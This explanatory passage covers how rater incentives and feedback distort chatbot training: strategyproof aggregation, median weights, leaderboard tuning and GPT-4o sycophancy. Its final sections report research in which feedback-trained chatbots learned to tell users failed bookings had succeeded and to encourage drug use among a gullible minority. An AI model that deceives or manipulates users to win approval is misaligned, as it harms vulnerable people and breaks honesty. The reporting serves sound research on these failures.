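The paper's example with two raters shows why a standard method fails. In an invented version of that example, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about friendliness. The chatbot can give balanced answers, which score ½ for brevity and ½ for friendliness, or blunt ones, which score ¾ for brevity and 0 for friendliness. The method uses each rater's votes to estimate what she wants, then picks the style with the higher total score.

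| The rater who wants brevity | Total for balanced answers | Total for blunt answers | Chatbot's style | Her true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes honestly | 1 | ¾ | Balanced | ½ |
| Pretends to dislike friendliness | ½ | ¾ | Blunt | ¾ |

By pretending, she cancels out the other rater's preference for friendliness. She has a reason to lie only because the two raters want different things and the method compromises between them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the least satisfied rater can reward lying in the same way.

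They prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that rules out such lies completely, in the worst case delivers at most $1/k$ of the benefit that the best possible chatbot would give $k$ raters. The proof relies on Gibbard's theorem, under which a strategyproof method can do little besides follow one rater or choose between two fixed outcomes.

Suppose the method follows one of ten raters, who values style X at 1 and style Y at 0.99. The other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The method picks X, for a total benefit of 1, although Y would have given 9.99.

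### A median that one rater can't drag

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by making stronger assumptions. They suppose that each rater gives a weight to each of several features, and that the chatbot can vary each feature independently. Their method estimates every rater's weights from her votes, then uses the median weight for each feature. Votes leave some uncertainty about the weights, so the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data.

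With a single feature, the median helps for the same reason it did with the housemates' thermostat. Suppose the feature is length, so a rater with a positive weight wants long answers and one with a negative weight wants short ones. The chatbot writes long answers if the combined weight is positive and short ones if it is negative. Three raters have true weights of −2, −1 and 1.

| Weights that the votes suggest | Mean | Result with the mean | Median | Result with the median |
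|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 1 (all honest) | −0.67 | Short | −1 | Short |
| −2, −1, 5 (third rater exaggerates) | 0.67 | Long | −1 | Short |

With the mean, the third rater gets the long answers she wants by exaggerating, and the group's total benefit falls from 2 to −2. With the median, the answers stay short whether she claims a weight of 5 or 500. The other two raters already have what they want, so nobody gains by lying.

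A rater can exaggerate her preferences through her votes. Under the logistic model, a rater who gives length a weight of 1 picks the longer of two answers 73% of the time if they differ by one unit of length. To pass for someone with a weight of 5, she has to pick the longer answer 99% of the time. An unusually consistent rater may therefore be exaggerating, or she may just have a strong preference.

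The median is the same in these cases, so it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the true weights were −1, −1 and 5, long answers would be better for the group as a whole, but using the median would still produce short ones. The median also gives no protection against fake accounts. If the third rater opened two more accounts and voted honestly from all three, the weights would be −2, −1, 1, 1 and 1, and the median would be 1.

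The method also needs a lot of data. For $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each rater, the most that a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so she may still gain a little. The loss in quality compared with the best chatbot is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

when the votes cover the relevant behaviour well. More raters reduce the first part but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same, which means eight times as many votes in total. A company could ask this of paid raters, but most users click a thumb only now and then. It would also have to record who cast each vote, which standard training doesn't use. The results are mathematical, and the paper reports no test on a real chatbot.

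### When sincere votes mislead

Honest raters can also push a chatbot in a direction that nobody wants. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model on the leaderboard, where it came second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to human voters, and that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well. Voters may well have sincerely preferred those answers, but their votes were a poor measure of the model people could use. Under its current policy, Arena lists a model before its public release only if the company confirms in writing that it will release the identical model.

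OpenAI reported another such problem in 2025, when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's account as one of the disclosures that have drawn attention to the risks of learning from users' feedback. Users who give a thumbs-up to flattering answers may be sincere, but a company that trains on enough of these votes will get a sycophantic model. This is a regressional or extremal Goodhart failure, which can happen without an adversary.

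### Models that game their raters

Training can even produce a chatbot that exploits its raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of their tests, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

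In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to vote against answers that mentioned the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In another, simulated users talked about problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. Even when these few were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others sound advice. It could tell the groups apart using background information about each user. In the main experiment, this information included hints that the users who rewarded encouragement were gullible, but the result held without such hints.

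The sensible votes of the other 98% of raters didn't prevent this, because those raters were teaching the chatbot how to answer people like themselves. For much the same reason, votes on other topics didn't protect Zephyr-7B from false claims.

The vulnerable users trained the chatbot unintentionally and were worse off as a result. But Williams and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately use feedback to train a chatbot to behave harmfully only towards people with a particular profile. They didn't test whether a real user could do this.

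Their attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success but led it to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

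Language models played all the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. They admit that one setting is unrealistic. In it, users rate the chatbot higher after following its harmful advice and enjoying the result. As evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found that training on human ratings can lead a model to mislead its raters about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a chatbot usually has no information about the individual rater and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.
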